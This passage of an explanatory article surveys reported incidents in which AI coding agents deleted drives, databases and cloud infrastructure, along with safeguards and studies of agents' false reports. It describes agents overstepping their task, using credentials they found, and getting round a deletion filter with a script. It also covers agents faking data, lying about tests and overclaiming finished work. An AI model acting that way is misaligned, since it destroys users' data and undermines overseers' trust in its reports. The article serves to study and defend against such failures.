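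Limiting a token's lifetime helps with forgotten tokens. Abdelwahab described the one at PocketOS as long-lived, while Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour. If Crane had used an hour-long token for his domains and then forgotten the file, the agent would have found an expired token, unless he had created it within the previous hour. The protection is weaker if the app also stores a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire. A short lifetime also doesn't stop an agent that already has a valid token, because a deletion takes seconds.

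Railway recommends its MCP server partly because users sign in through a browser, which leaves no token on disk. The server offers a fixed set of tools, but an agent that can also run shell commands can ignore the server and send its own web request with any other token it finds, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent cannot "go rogue" when using the server is too strong. Abdelwahab himself writes that the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's existing protections by going directly to an older part of the API.

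### Secrets the agent can read

The agent found the domain token on its own; Crane hadn't given it the token. Narrowing the credential that PocketOS had intended the agent to use would therefore not have prevented the deletion. Whoever sets up an agent needs to check every credential it can reach, including those left over from other work.

The simplest remedy is to delete a token when its job is finished. On Railway, the deletion takes effect immediately. A token that people still need is safer in a password manager that a person must unlock than in a text file. The agent can also run in a sandbox that exposes only the project folder. A sandbox would have helped at PocketOS if the token was outside that folder, but Crane says only that the token was in an unrelated file, which could have been inside the project.

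Secrets can also reach an agent through ordinary commands. Railway's CLI has a command that prints a project's variables, which may include database passwords. An agent signed in to the CLI may be able to get a password this way even if no file on the machine contains one. Administrators can mark an environment as restricted to hide its variables from other members, but an agent using an administrator's login can still see them.

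Railway advises coding agents in a user's terminal to use its command-line tool, whose login command saves a session on the machine. The user doesn't have to paste a token anywhere, but the session still gives the agent the user's permissions, which may include deleting production.

### What narrow access costs

Narrow tokens take more work to set up, and posts on Railway's support forum show that this pushes people towards broad ones. In the post *Railway CLI*, wayne wanted to run automated tests in a temporary environment for each proposed code change. A project token works in only one environment, so he would have needed a new token each time. He tried a broader account token instead.

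Confusion about tokens also leads people to use broader credentials than they need. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao had a workspace token that failed and hadn't realised that workspace and account tokens were different. Railway advised using an account token for those resources. In *Railway CLI rejects newly created tokens for non-interactive CI auth*, a reply recommends an account token for a script that only deploys one service to staging. Another user in that thread wrote that his deployment still failed "even with a personal unscoped token". He had given up the protection of a narrow token, though its scope may not have caused the failure.

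These users were trying to get something working, and a broad token is the quickest way to rule out a permissions error. Nothing prompts them to replace it once the job runs. After the PocketOS deletion, people in sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* asked for tokens with narrower scopes. One of them thought users would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file.

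Restricting credentials also prevents the agent from finishing some work. *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config* (veveeavatar) describes an assistant that couldn't configure a project with the token its user had supplied. Railway's automated reply explained that project tokens cannot run certain account-level commands, such as the one that lists a user's projects. An agent without write access to production cannot repair a live service overnight or apply an urgent database change, so the company needs a person on call. An hour-long token may expire in the middle of a longer job. Peer review takes a second engineer's time, and during an outage customers wait while that engineer reads the proposal.

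Narrowing an agent's token can increase the danger if broader tokens are still within its reach. The PocketOS deletion began with a credential that didn't work. An agent whose token fails may search for another and find an administrator's token left in a nearby file. A company should therefore remove the broad tokens before it narrows the agent's own.

For occasional jobs that need more access, a person can create a token for the job and delete it afterwards, or do the job without the agent. If Crane changed domains only now and then, he could have signed in to Railway, made each change himself and signed out, leaving no token on his machine.

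## Commands that hit the wrong target

Some agents need permission to delete things, such as files when clearing a build cache or servers when managing infrastructure. Narrow credentials help less when an agent is allowed to delete something but is wrong about what its command will affect. Since 2025, agents have reportedly destroyed data because they were wrong about whether a folder existed, where a path led, or which database an address belonged to.

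### A folder that may never have existed

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant for the terminal, in a folder of experiments on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename that folder and move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". Gemini could not rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. It ran `mkdir`, which creates a folder, and then this command:

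```text
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder, and the two dots stand for the folder one level up. The files disappeared, and Gemini could not find them. According to Gupta's explanation in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, `mkdir` failed to create the folder, Gemini carried on as if it existed, and the moves overwrote all but one of the files.

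This could happen because the Windows `move` command also renames files. If the destination is an existing folder, `move` puts the file inside it. If nothing with that name exists, `move` gives the file that name instead. Suppose the folder contains three files, and the agent moves them one at a time to "anuraag_xyz project", with Windows set to overwrite without asking:

| Command moves | If the folder exists | If the folder is missing |
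|---|---|---|
| `a.txt` | The folder contains `a.txt`. | `a.txt` becomes a file named "anuraag_xyz project". |
| `b.txt` | The folder contains `a.txt` and `b.txt`. | `b.txt` takes that name and replaces the first file. |
| `c.txt` | The folder contains all three files. | `c.txt` replaces the second file. Only its contents survive. |

Readers of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, disputed this explanation in a discussion that frontpage reproduces. One pointed out that when a move command with an asterisk matches several files and the destination folder is missing, Windows stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another noted that overwriting would have left one file named "anuraag_xyz project", and no such file appeared in the session. But Gemini afterwards found only subfolders in the original location, where the files should have stayed if Windows had refused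 the move. Other readers suspected Gemini's sandbox, because the new folder was outside the project.

Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool worked and that AI had helped with his analysis. He also filed a bug report with what he presented as the full session log, according to an editor's note in the AI Incident Database. The account is based on his post and that log. Even the failure of `mkdir` is an inference, since Gemini wrote only that the command had "likely failed silently".

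### A cache clean-up that reached a whole drive

Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer, was using Google's Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, to make an app that would sort his photos into folders by rating. While troubleshooting, he needed to restart the app's server, and Windows Central reports that he had to clear its cache first. He asked the agent to do it. The intended target was a folder inside the project, such as `.vite`, where a web development tool keeps temporary files. AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE*, an entry dated 27 November 2025, records the command that the agent ran instead:

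```text
rmdir /s /q d:\
```

`rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. `d:\` is the root, or top level, of the D: drive. The command deleted the drive's contents, and the user said he could recover little of the data. According to Slashdot, the agent was in Turbo mode, which lets it run commands without user input.

The story comes from the user's Reddit post and a video, according to TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*. Google said it was investigating. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, the only explanation for the wrong path, a "path parsing error", comes from the agent's review of its own logs.

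A similar failure in the editor Cursor left better evidence. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, a user described asking the agent in June 2026 to move a folder from his desktop to another drive. The move worked. The agent then tried to remove the empty original folder, with a command of this form:

```text
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\...\Desktop\...\""
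```

The command has one pair of quotation marks inside another. The agent put a backslash before each inner mark, which in many programming languages makes the mark part of the text. The Windows command interpreter, `cmd.exe`, doesn't follow that convention. A backslash by itself means the root of the current drive, so `cmd.exe` probably treated the first stray backslash as the folder to delete. The output lists thousands of protected files whose paths begin with a bare backslash, which is consistent with this explanation. The user lost about 200 GB and had to reinstall Windows.

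Cursor's staff replied that the report matched behaviour they already knew about on Windows. They said the same in the thread *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, where an agent trying to delete one add-on for an image-generation program started deleting from the root of the D: drive. They could not say in either thread when a fix would arrive.

The same quoting error may explain the Antigravity deletion, but nobody has published the full command line needed to check. In a post headed *CRITICAL BUG* on Google's developer forum, another user reported that Antigravity had wiped a C: drive, but that account also comes from one person.

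### Folders that point elsewhere

On Windows, a junction is an entry that looks like a folder but leads to a different one. Developers use junctions to avoid keeping two copies of large files. In a test environment, for example, `test\data` might be a junction to `live\data`, so a program that opens `test\data\prices.csv` gets the live file. A deletion tool that recognises junctions removes only the link, but one that treats the junction as an ordinary folder goes inside and deletes the live files too.

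In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,218 of one developer's files in 103 seconds. He had asked it to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, and one of the jobs was to rebuild a testing environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated junctions, which are links to other folders, as real folders and followed them into the live working files. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files, so he could not use it to recover them.

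SC Media UK summarised TechRadar's article *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, which relied on a Reddit post that the poster has since deleted. The two reports therefore share one source. SC Media UK's summary doesn't include the command, so it is unclear whether the agent wrote its own deletion script or called a tool that follows junctions.

### An inventory from another computer

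Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the servers, network and database behind the DataTalks.Club course platform. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026) describes his own part in the deletion in unusual detail.

He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to configuration files. These files define what should exist. A separate state file lists what Terraform has already created and links each item in the configuration to the identifier of a real server, database or network. Terraform uses that list to determine what is missing. If a network exists in the cloud but not in the state file, Terraform proposes building it again, as freeCodeCamp explains.

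Let $C$ be the resources in the configuration and $S$ the resources in the state file. Leaving aside changes to existing resources, Terraform's two relevant commands do the following:

$$\texttt{apply}\text{ creates } C \setminus S, \qquad \texttt{destroy}\text{ removes } S.$$

Grigorev wanted to add a second website to the same Terraform setup. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he shared the setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He was working on a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform planned to create everything in the configuration. He told Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the plan listed about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. The agent was running without permission checks and had begun creating them while he was still taking in the number.

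Grigorev stopped it, but some duplicate resources already existed. He told Claude to delete only the new resources, leave production alone, and show him the list first. Claude began removing duplicates one at a time through Amazon's command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied an archive of his old Terraform folder, including the original state file, to the new computer. He told Claude about the archive, intending it to be used for comparison. Claude unpacked it into the working folder, and the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing.

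The agent then had trouble with the remaining duplicates and switched to `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This reasoning was sound for the earlier state file, when $S$ contained only the duplicates, but $S$ now contained the production system. The command removed the database with two and a half years of course submissions, along with the network and load balancers. It would have left any remaining duplicates in place, because they were no longer in $S$.

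The production system was lost when the missing state file was restored and nobody checked which inventory `destroy` would use. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing file started the trouble, but by itself it led only to duplicates.

Grigorev's two accounts differ slightly on the final step. In his post, the agent announced the command and he let it run, while in the interview, the agent suggested it and he agreed. Tom's Hardware based its report on his account. He reports that AWS confirmed the deletion and restored the database about 24 hours later, but AWS has not published its own version.

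### A production database used as scratch space

Prisma is a toolkit that programs use to work with databases. Its command `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of a database's structure and prints the differences. If one version exists only as a folder of migration scripts, Prisma runs them in a "shadow" database to find out what structure they produce. It clears that database first so that leftovers from earlier runs don't affect the result.

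In July 2026 a developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website with Claude Opus 5. He had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and passed the live database's address as `--shadow-database-url`. Prisma clears any shadow database, so it cleared the live one and began to rebuild it from the migrations folder.

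The folder was out of date. According to Antipov, the reset affected all 22 tables, and two of them, which held blog posts and access keys, disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The site lost its users and reviews, nearly 130 entries about software tools, and 21 comparison configurations. The developer could reconstruct much of this data. Antipov's source is the developer's Reddit post, and neither Anthropic nor Supabase, which hosted the database, has separately confirmed the account.

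The command's name probably made the mistake harder to spot. `diff` usually means a comparison that changes nothing, and this command doesn't modify the databases it compares. The danger was in an extra setting that only someone familiar with shadow databases would recognise as destructive.

### The professor's notes

William Baude asked Claude only to correct page numbers. In a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Claude reported that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and "all top-level Class N 2023 notes." It also reported that its page check had found one wrong citation and that it had not yet edited the notes.

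The deletion was therefore not a failed edit. "Top-level" suggests that the agent removed files directly inside one folder but not those in its subfolders. One guess is that it was cleaning up temporary files and used too broad a filename pattern. Neither the command nor the model is known, so we can't say what the agent was wrong about. The account relies on Baude's posts and his screenshot of the message.

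### Reading back after a change

In the better-documented cases, the agent had a reasonable target in mind and issued a command that affected something else. If $I$ is the set of things the agent meant to affect and $A$ the set that the command actually affects, the damage is

$$A \setminus I.$$

The agent's explanation of its command describes $I$. To prevent the damage, a person or program has to work out $A$ from the current state of the system before the command runs.

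In a read-back check, the agent inspects the system after a step to see whether the step had the intended effect. In Gupta's case, the agent could have listed the parent folder after `mkdir` to see whether "anuraag_xyz project" was there. Checking the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, is not always enough. A user of the note-taking program Obsidian reported in *Obsidian CLI* that its command-line tool printed an error when a move failed but still returned zero, the code for success. In *Cursor fails to use mv*, a Cursor user wrote that the editor showed shell commands as successful when they had failed in the sandbox.

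An agent may be unable to check whether a command worked. Gemini had tried to put the files outside the project folder, and it said its security restrictions kept it from searching there. If an agent can't see the result of a step, it should treat the step as failed and leave the original files where they are.

Some commands can include the check. In `move a.txt "..\anuraag_xyz project\"`, the backslash at the end means that the destination can only be a folder. One of the Hacker News readers tried this form with a missing folder, and Windows reported that it could not find the path and moved nothing. On Linux, `mv -t` requires an existing folder, and `mv --no-clobber` does not overwrite existing files. An agent that used these forms by default would not need to run a separate check.

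Reading back would also have helped Grigorev. After unpacking the archive, the agent could have run `terraform state list`, which prints the contents of the state file, and the output would have included the production database.

For the other deletions, a check afterwards comes too late and can give false reassurance. The Cursor command that emptied the C: drive was followed on the same line by a short program that tested whether the desktop folder still existed. The test would give the expected result, that the folder was gone, even if the entire drive had been lost. A useful check must also cover things that should not have changed, such as the number of files in neighbouring folders, but even then it only detects the damage sooner.

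### Dry runs

A dry run, such as `terraform plan`, shows what a command would do without doing it. Grigorev noticed the problem when he saw a hundred resources on the plan's list, but the dry run failed as a safeguard because the agent ran `apply` before he had finished reading.

A dry run before `destroy` would have listed the production database for removal. Terraform can also save a plan to a file and carry out exactly that plan later, but it rejects the plan as stale if the state has changed in between. If the agent had saved a deletion plan while $S$ contained only duplicates, Terraform would have rejected it after the state file swap. A person, or a program that compares the plan with a list of permitted deletions, still has to check it, because Terraform would have accepted a plan made after the swap and deleted the production database.

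A list of the files to be deleted would probably have been enough to alert Baude, since one of them had "FINAL syllabus" in its name. If Gupta's explanation is right, a preview of each file's old and new location would have shown the same new name for every file.

Antipov's article recommends dry runs for changes to a database's structure. In the Prisma case, the agent was already running a command for inspecting differences, and that command did the damage. An agent or its supervisor has to know that a preview has no side effects before relying on it. A preview that uses a shadow database does have side effects, which are harmless only if that database is disposable.

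Windows has a similar gap. The deletion command in PowerShell, a newer Windows command interpreter, has a `-WhatIf` option that lists what it would remove, but for a folder it normally lists only the folder itself, not its contents. The developer with the junctions would have seen the correct path to his test environment. `rmdir` has no preview option. An agent can list the folder first, but it must pass the path to both commands in exactly the same way. If the quotation marks are wrong only in the deletion command, the agent lists one folder and empties another.

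### Resolving the target before deleting

A path is a name, and the operating system decides what it refers to. Resolving a path means working out its full location, including any junctions or links along the way. A program can then compare the result with the folder in which it may delete things. Suppose the photo app is in `D:\photo-app`. In Python, the check could look like this:

```python
root = os.path.realpath(r"D:\photo-app")
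target = os.path.realpath(r"D:\photo-app\.vite")
if target == root or os.path.commonpath([root, target]) != root:
    raise SystemExit("Refusing to delete outside the project")
shutil.rmtree(target)
```

`realpath` resolves each path, and `commonpath` finds the part they share. For the cache folder, the shared part is the project folder, so the deletion goes ahead. If the target has become `D:\`, the shared part is `D:\`, and the program stops. The code also passes the resolved path directly to the deletion function, so no command interpreter can misread the quotation marks after the check. This code would have prevented the Cursor deletion and, if the target was as reported, the Antigravity one.

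Cursor's staff agreed that a recursive deletion should need confirmation if its resolved target is the drive root, the home folder or anything above the workspace. Cursor's protection at the time mainly recognised `rm`, the Unix deletion command, so it could miss `rmdir`. More generally, an agent can get around a filter that looks for particular words by deleting files another way. Grigorev repeated a story from Twitter in which a filter stopped OpenAI's Codex from running `rm -rf`, and Codex wrote a Python script that deleted the files anyway. The check has to be in a layer that every deletion passes through, such as the operating system's permissions.

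A deletion program has to check every entry for junctions and remove them without entering them, because checking only the starting folder can miss junctions further down. The test environment's own path was presumably inside the project and would have passed such a check, but the folders below it contained junctions. Python's `rmtree` has handled junctions this way on Windows since version 3.8, but a homemade loop that opens each folder in turn may not.

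Databases and cloud resources can be resolved too, but their addresses are less reliable than paths. One database can have several addresses, such as one for direct connections and another for a shared connection service, so comparing addresses as text may miss a match. Querying the database is safer. A shadow database should contain nothing of value, and an agent that counted the tables before running Prisma would have found 22 of them, with users and reviews inside.

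None of this would have saved Baude's notes if they were in the folder he had asked Claude to work on, since that location was permitted. The notes differed from temporary files in that they had existed before the session began. An agent, or preferably its harness, can record every file and cloud resource the agent creates and limit clean-ups to those. Grigorev asked for the same limit when he told Claude to delete only the new resources. If the identifiers of those resources had been recorded, a program could have compared them with the state file and found that `destroy` would remove other resources.

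### Stopping after an unexpected result

Several agents received a warning before the worst damage. Gemini could not rename a folder and may then have failed to create one. Terraform's plan listed a hundred resources instead of a handful. Claude could not delete some of the duplicates. Each time, the agent found another way to continue. Another Hacker News reader wrote that the phrase "Let's try a different approach" made him nervous with Claude too, because Claude often used it when the task had become impossible and it should have told him so.

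An agent can follow a rule to stop after surprises only if it has recorded what it expected. Before running a command, the agent could write down how many items the command should affect, and the harness could refuse to proceed if the preview showed a very different number. A limit of ten new resources would have stopped Grigorev's first `apply` before it created anything. For the developer with the junctions, a count that followed links as the deletion did would have shown tens of thousands more files than a test environment should contain. Without such a limit, a person had 103 seconds to notice the deletion, which removed about 468 files per second.

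The rule wouldn't have helped with Prisma or Antigravity, where one command did all the damage. Claude did stop and check for damage in the Prisma case, according to Antipov, but by then the tables were gone.

Grigorev's case also shows that stopping the agent once is not enough. He interrupted it while the production system was still intact and correctly identified the missing state file. He lost the system during the clean-up, when he and the agent were working on the same files with different assumptions about what had finished. After an interruption, the agent should check the current state again before it deletes anything, and it should not switch from a narrow command to a broader one just because the narrow one fails. Deleting resources by identifier could remove only what the agent named, whereas `destroy` removed everything the state file listed at that moment.

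Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared online storage, so Terraform uses the same inventory from any computer. He also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and instead reads each plan and types the command himself.

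## What agents say after the damage

After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, it told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the data, but the rollback worked. The Register collected Lemkin's other complaints from the same days. He wrote that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports and had lied about a unit test, an automatic check of one small part of a program. In a video, he said it had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

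Replit's documentation contradicted what the agent said about the rollback. The Stack quoted the quick-start guide, which states that a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and reverses database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known more about how unreliable AI is, he would have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it.

### Mistaken, invented or deceptive

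The Register wrote in its headline that Replit "told fibs", and Lemkin used the word "lying". But an agent can be wrong about a fact, make up a result, or try to mislead its user, and proving each of these takes different evidence.

The rollback claim could be a mistake. To find out, an investigator would need to know what the model had in its prompt and what it had tried. If it had never opened the guide or attempted a restore, it was guessing. If a restore had failed with an error, its conclusion was reasonable but based on a bad test. If the guide was in its prompt, ignorance would be a poor explanation. Researchers can also test what a model treats as true separately from what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this in simple text-based worlds by questioning the model and reading its internal representations. These measurements don't by themselves identify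 the cause of a failure, and nobody has published a comparable test of Replit's agent.

Comparing an agent's report with the log is enough to show that the agent invented a result. If it reported a passing test and the log contains no test run, or a failed one, the report was false regardless of the model's internal state. The fictional people are less clear-cut, because programmers often fill a database with made-up records for testing. The records count as a false report only if the agent presented them as real. Lemkin posted that the agent used fake data to hide bugs, but he did not publish the full session, so outsiders can't check how the agent described the records.

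Intent to deceive is the hardest to establish. The agent must have had the true answer available and given a false one, and the falsehood should depend on what the agent expects somebody to check. Evidence of this kind comes from another incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a July 2026 evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents expecting the scorer to read their transcripts had tested ways of tampering with them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

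Nothing comparable is public about Replit. The rollback claim also made the agent's error look worse than it was, so it seems more likely to have been a mistake than an attempt to hide the damage.

### How a model writes a confession

When Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the PocketOS database, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had acted without being asked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing".

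When Crane questioned the model, the conversation already contained the written rules, the deletion command and the server's response, and the model wrote an answer that fitted them. It has no separate record of its motives, so unless it wrote out its reasoning before the command and the harness kept that text, its explanation is a reconstruction. A different model given the same transcript could write much the same confession.

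Some of what the PocketOS agent wrote can be checked. Crane's messages would show whether he had asked for a deletion, and the log of tool calls would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. But the log can't show whether the agent had guessed, as it claimed, that the deletion would affect only staging.

The rule the agent quoted is also narrower than its confession implies. It forbids destructive git commands, such as a force push, which can overwrite the shared history of a project's code. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. The agent argued afterwards that the deletion broke the rule too, because it was "far worse than a force push". This may be a sensible reading, but it doesn't show that the agent considered the rule before it acted.

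The Replit agent's confession probably contains a factual error. The agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and had destroyed months of Lemkin's work, as quoted in Landymore's *Google's AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology*. But on 17 July, around the day of the deletion, Lemkin had written that he was three and a half days into the project. Unless the agent meant earlier work on the data, it overstated the loss, which gives readers even less reason to trust its claim that it panicked.

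*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to discount such first-person reports. First, models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings and reasons, so a model can produce these descriptions without any link to its own situation. Second, models can play characters, and the same model could convincingly play one that panicked or one that didn't.

The user's tone also shapes the reply. The owner of the wiped D: drive asked Google's Antigravity agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete everything. It answered that he had not and that it was "horrified". When he said he had lost everything, it said it was "absolutely devastated". Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* attributes the PocketOS agent's similar tone to the obsequiousness of the underlying chatbot models.

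The useful part of the Antigravity reply was a sentence that traced the loss to a command in the log. Models can be good at this kind of work. Willison (2025) reproduced a diagnosis by Claude after Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. Claude read the log and picked out this command:

```text
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The last item, `~/`, stands for the user's entire home folder. Claude referred to the agent that ran the command as "the Claude Code instance", so it was apparently explaining the log of a different session. It could do this without any memory of the event, and anyone who knows the notation can check its explanation against the command.

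### Tests of self-knowledge

Experiments give little support to the idea that a model has special insight into its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving up a correct answer under pressure or breaking a policy. The models then predicted how often they would behave this way in different situations. Predictions from a description of the situation had a correlation of 0.04 with the models' actual behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was just as high, at 0.28, when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves.

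Blandfort and Pawar tested forecasts, but an agent confesses after the event, when it can find many of the facts in the transcript. In one comparison close to that situation, they gave each model a record of its own past behaviour and gave the same record to a separate model acting as an analyst. The analyst's predictions scored 0.28 and the models' own scored 0.19. The record helped, but the models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

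The models also estimated that they behave harmfully about 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general. The confessions lean towards self-blame instead, and neither the estimates nor the confessions are good evidence about the models. Perhaps models describe themselves favourably when asked a neutral question about future conduct, and apologise when asked an angry one about a deleted database.

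Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied accounts written after the work. They used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and compared each agent's stated plan $P$, the log of its tool calls $L$ and its final report $R$. They reduced all three to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Let $\text{LCS}$ be the length of the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in two sequences. Their index is

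$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P) - \text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}.$$

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a program. It reads and edits the file but never runs the program, then reports that it did all three. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the index is $(3-2)/3$, or about 0.33. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

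When agents followed their plans, their reports tended to match the log. The further they departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the abandoned plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. The measure is coarse, since a typical report made only four claims. Still, a deletion is almost always a departure from the plan, so the agent's report afterward may describe the job it set out to do rather than what it did.

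Agents' causal explanations have a similar weakness. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was repairing silent audio playback. A preliminary assessment had suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that this component carried no audio, although none of its tests had isolated the cause.

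Their study also shows why an agent's admission doesn't establish what happened. They collected 395 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. For 56 of them, the surviving records were not enough to determine the true state of the work.

### Agents that reported the loss at once

In some cases the agent told the user about the damage before anyone asked. According to Antipov, after the July 2026 database reset, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it was to blame for destroying the database and had to tell the developer immediately.

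William Baude's agent also reported its deletion unprompted. It listed what it had deleted, described how far it had got with the page numbers, and said that the files were "not restored". It asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox or whether it should try again through the browser, according to Tom's Hardware.

Baude could check every part of that message, and the suggestion about Dropbox was right. When he replied "WTF", the agent wrote that he was right to be angry and that it had deleted the files through its own carelessness. A user needs a message like the first one. The second resembles the PocketOS confession and contained no new facts about the files.

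Futurism describes a third unprompted report, from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work. Nick Davidov had asked it to organise his wife's desktop. It told him that its script had run `rm -rf` on a folder it took to be empty and had deleted their photo collection.

These reports come from users' posts and screenshots, so they can't show how often agents disclose damage without being asked. When an agent deletes something without saying so, the user may not notice for months and may never connect the loss with the agent. In all three cases the agent had also found evidence of the damage, and an agent that never checks for damage can't report it.

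### Measuring false claims of finished work

AI developers now test their models for false reports. Smyth and colleagues write that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 system cards, which describe each model's tests and risks. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents that it starts) without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

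Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, an independent test of whether agents open the files they say they reviewed. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within each model's context window. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it reached the agent. A second model read the agent's final report and judged whether the agent had claimed a complete review, admitted a gap or left the gap unmentioned.

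Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either falsely claimed full coverage (52.8%) or didn't mention the missed files (27.5%). The table gives results for five of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
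| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to use subagents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

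These rates don't apply to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding on purpose, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The test also doesn't show why the reports were wrong. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful. OpenAI blamed such training for false claims by its earlier model o3, and said it had reduced these claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

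Yang and colleagues found a lower rate in ordinary use. They compared 435 reports from real sessions with the preceding records, and 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved, often when it had done some real work. One agent sent a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but it was the previous version that had passed the health check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a session in which the agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Lemkin's complaint about his unit test is therefore plausible.

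*Truthgate* (2026) found a much better result in a small pilot. A coding agent based on the small model Qwen3.5-4B received tasks whose tests could not all pass, and an outside program re-ran the original tests on its finished work. In 36 runs the agent never hid a failure. When the prompt told it to say so if the tests could not all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs. After the researchers removed that sentence, it declared the job "done" in 4 of 12 runs, but still disclosed the problem in its report. These were toy tasks with one obvious contradiction, and with only 36 runs, the true rate of hidden failures could still be as high as about 8%.

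What the agent has already seen may explain the difference between the studies. A failing test is in the prompt when the agent writes its report, as the missing tables were for Opus 5, but a file the agent never opened produces no error message. If so, agents will be more honest about damage they have encountered than about checks they skipped. Nobody has yet tested this directly with deletions.

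### First steps after a deletion

The user should stop the agent's process and revoke its credentials before asking it anything. A typed "stop" may come too late, as Summer Yue found with her inbox, and an agent that tries to repair the damage can make it worse. If the agent deleted files from a local disk, the user should also stop saving anything to that disk, because new files can overwrite the deleted data.

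Next, the user should copy the full conversation, the commands with their output, and the hosting provider's request logs, and store them somewhere the agent can't write. The provider's logs are especially valuable because the agent didn't produce them and normally can't edit them. On Replit, the user has to make these copies before rolling back, because a rollback also discards the AI's conversation context after the checkpoint, according to the guide that The Stack quoted. That context may include the commands that caused the loss.

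The provider may have copies that neither the user nor the agent can see. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still had no answer about recovery. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway eventually restored the data and told Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*) that it keeps disaster backups in addition to users' own. A user in this position should ask the provider to preserve everything it has, and keep records created since the loss separate so that a later restore doesn't overwrite them.

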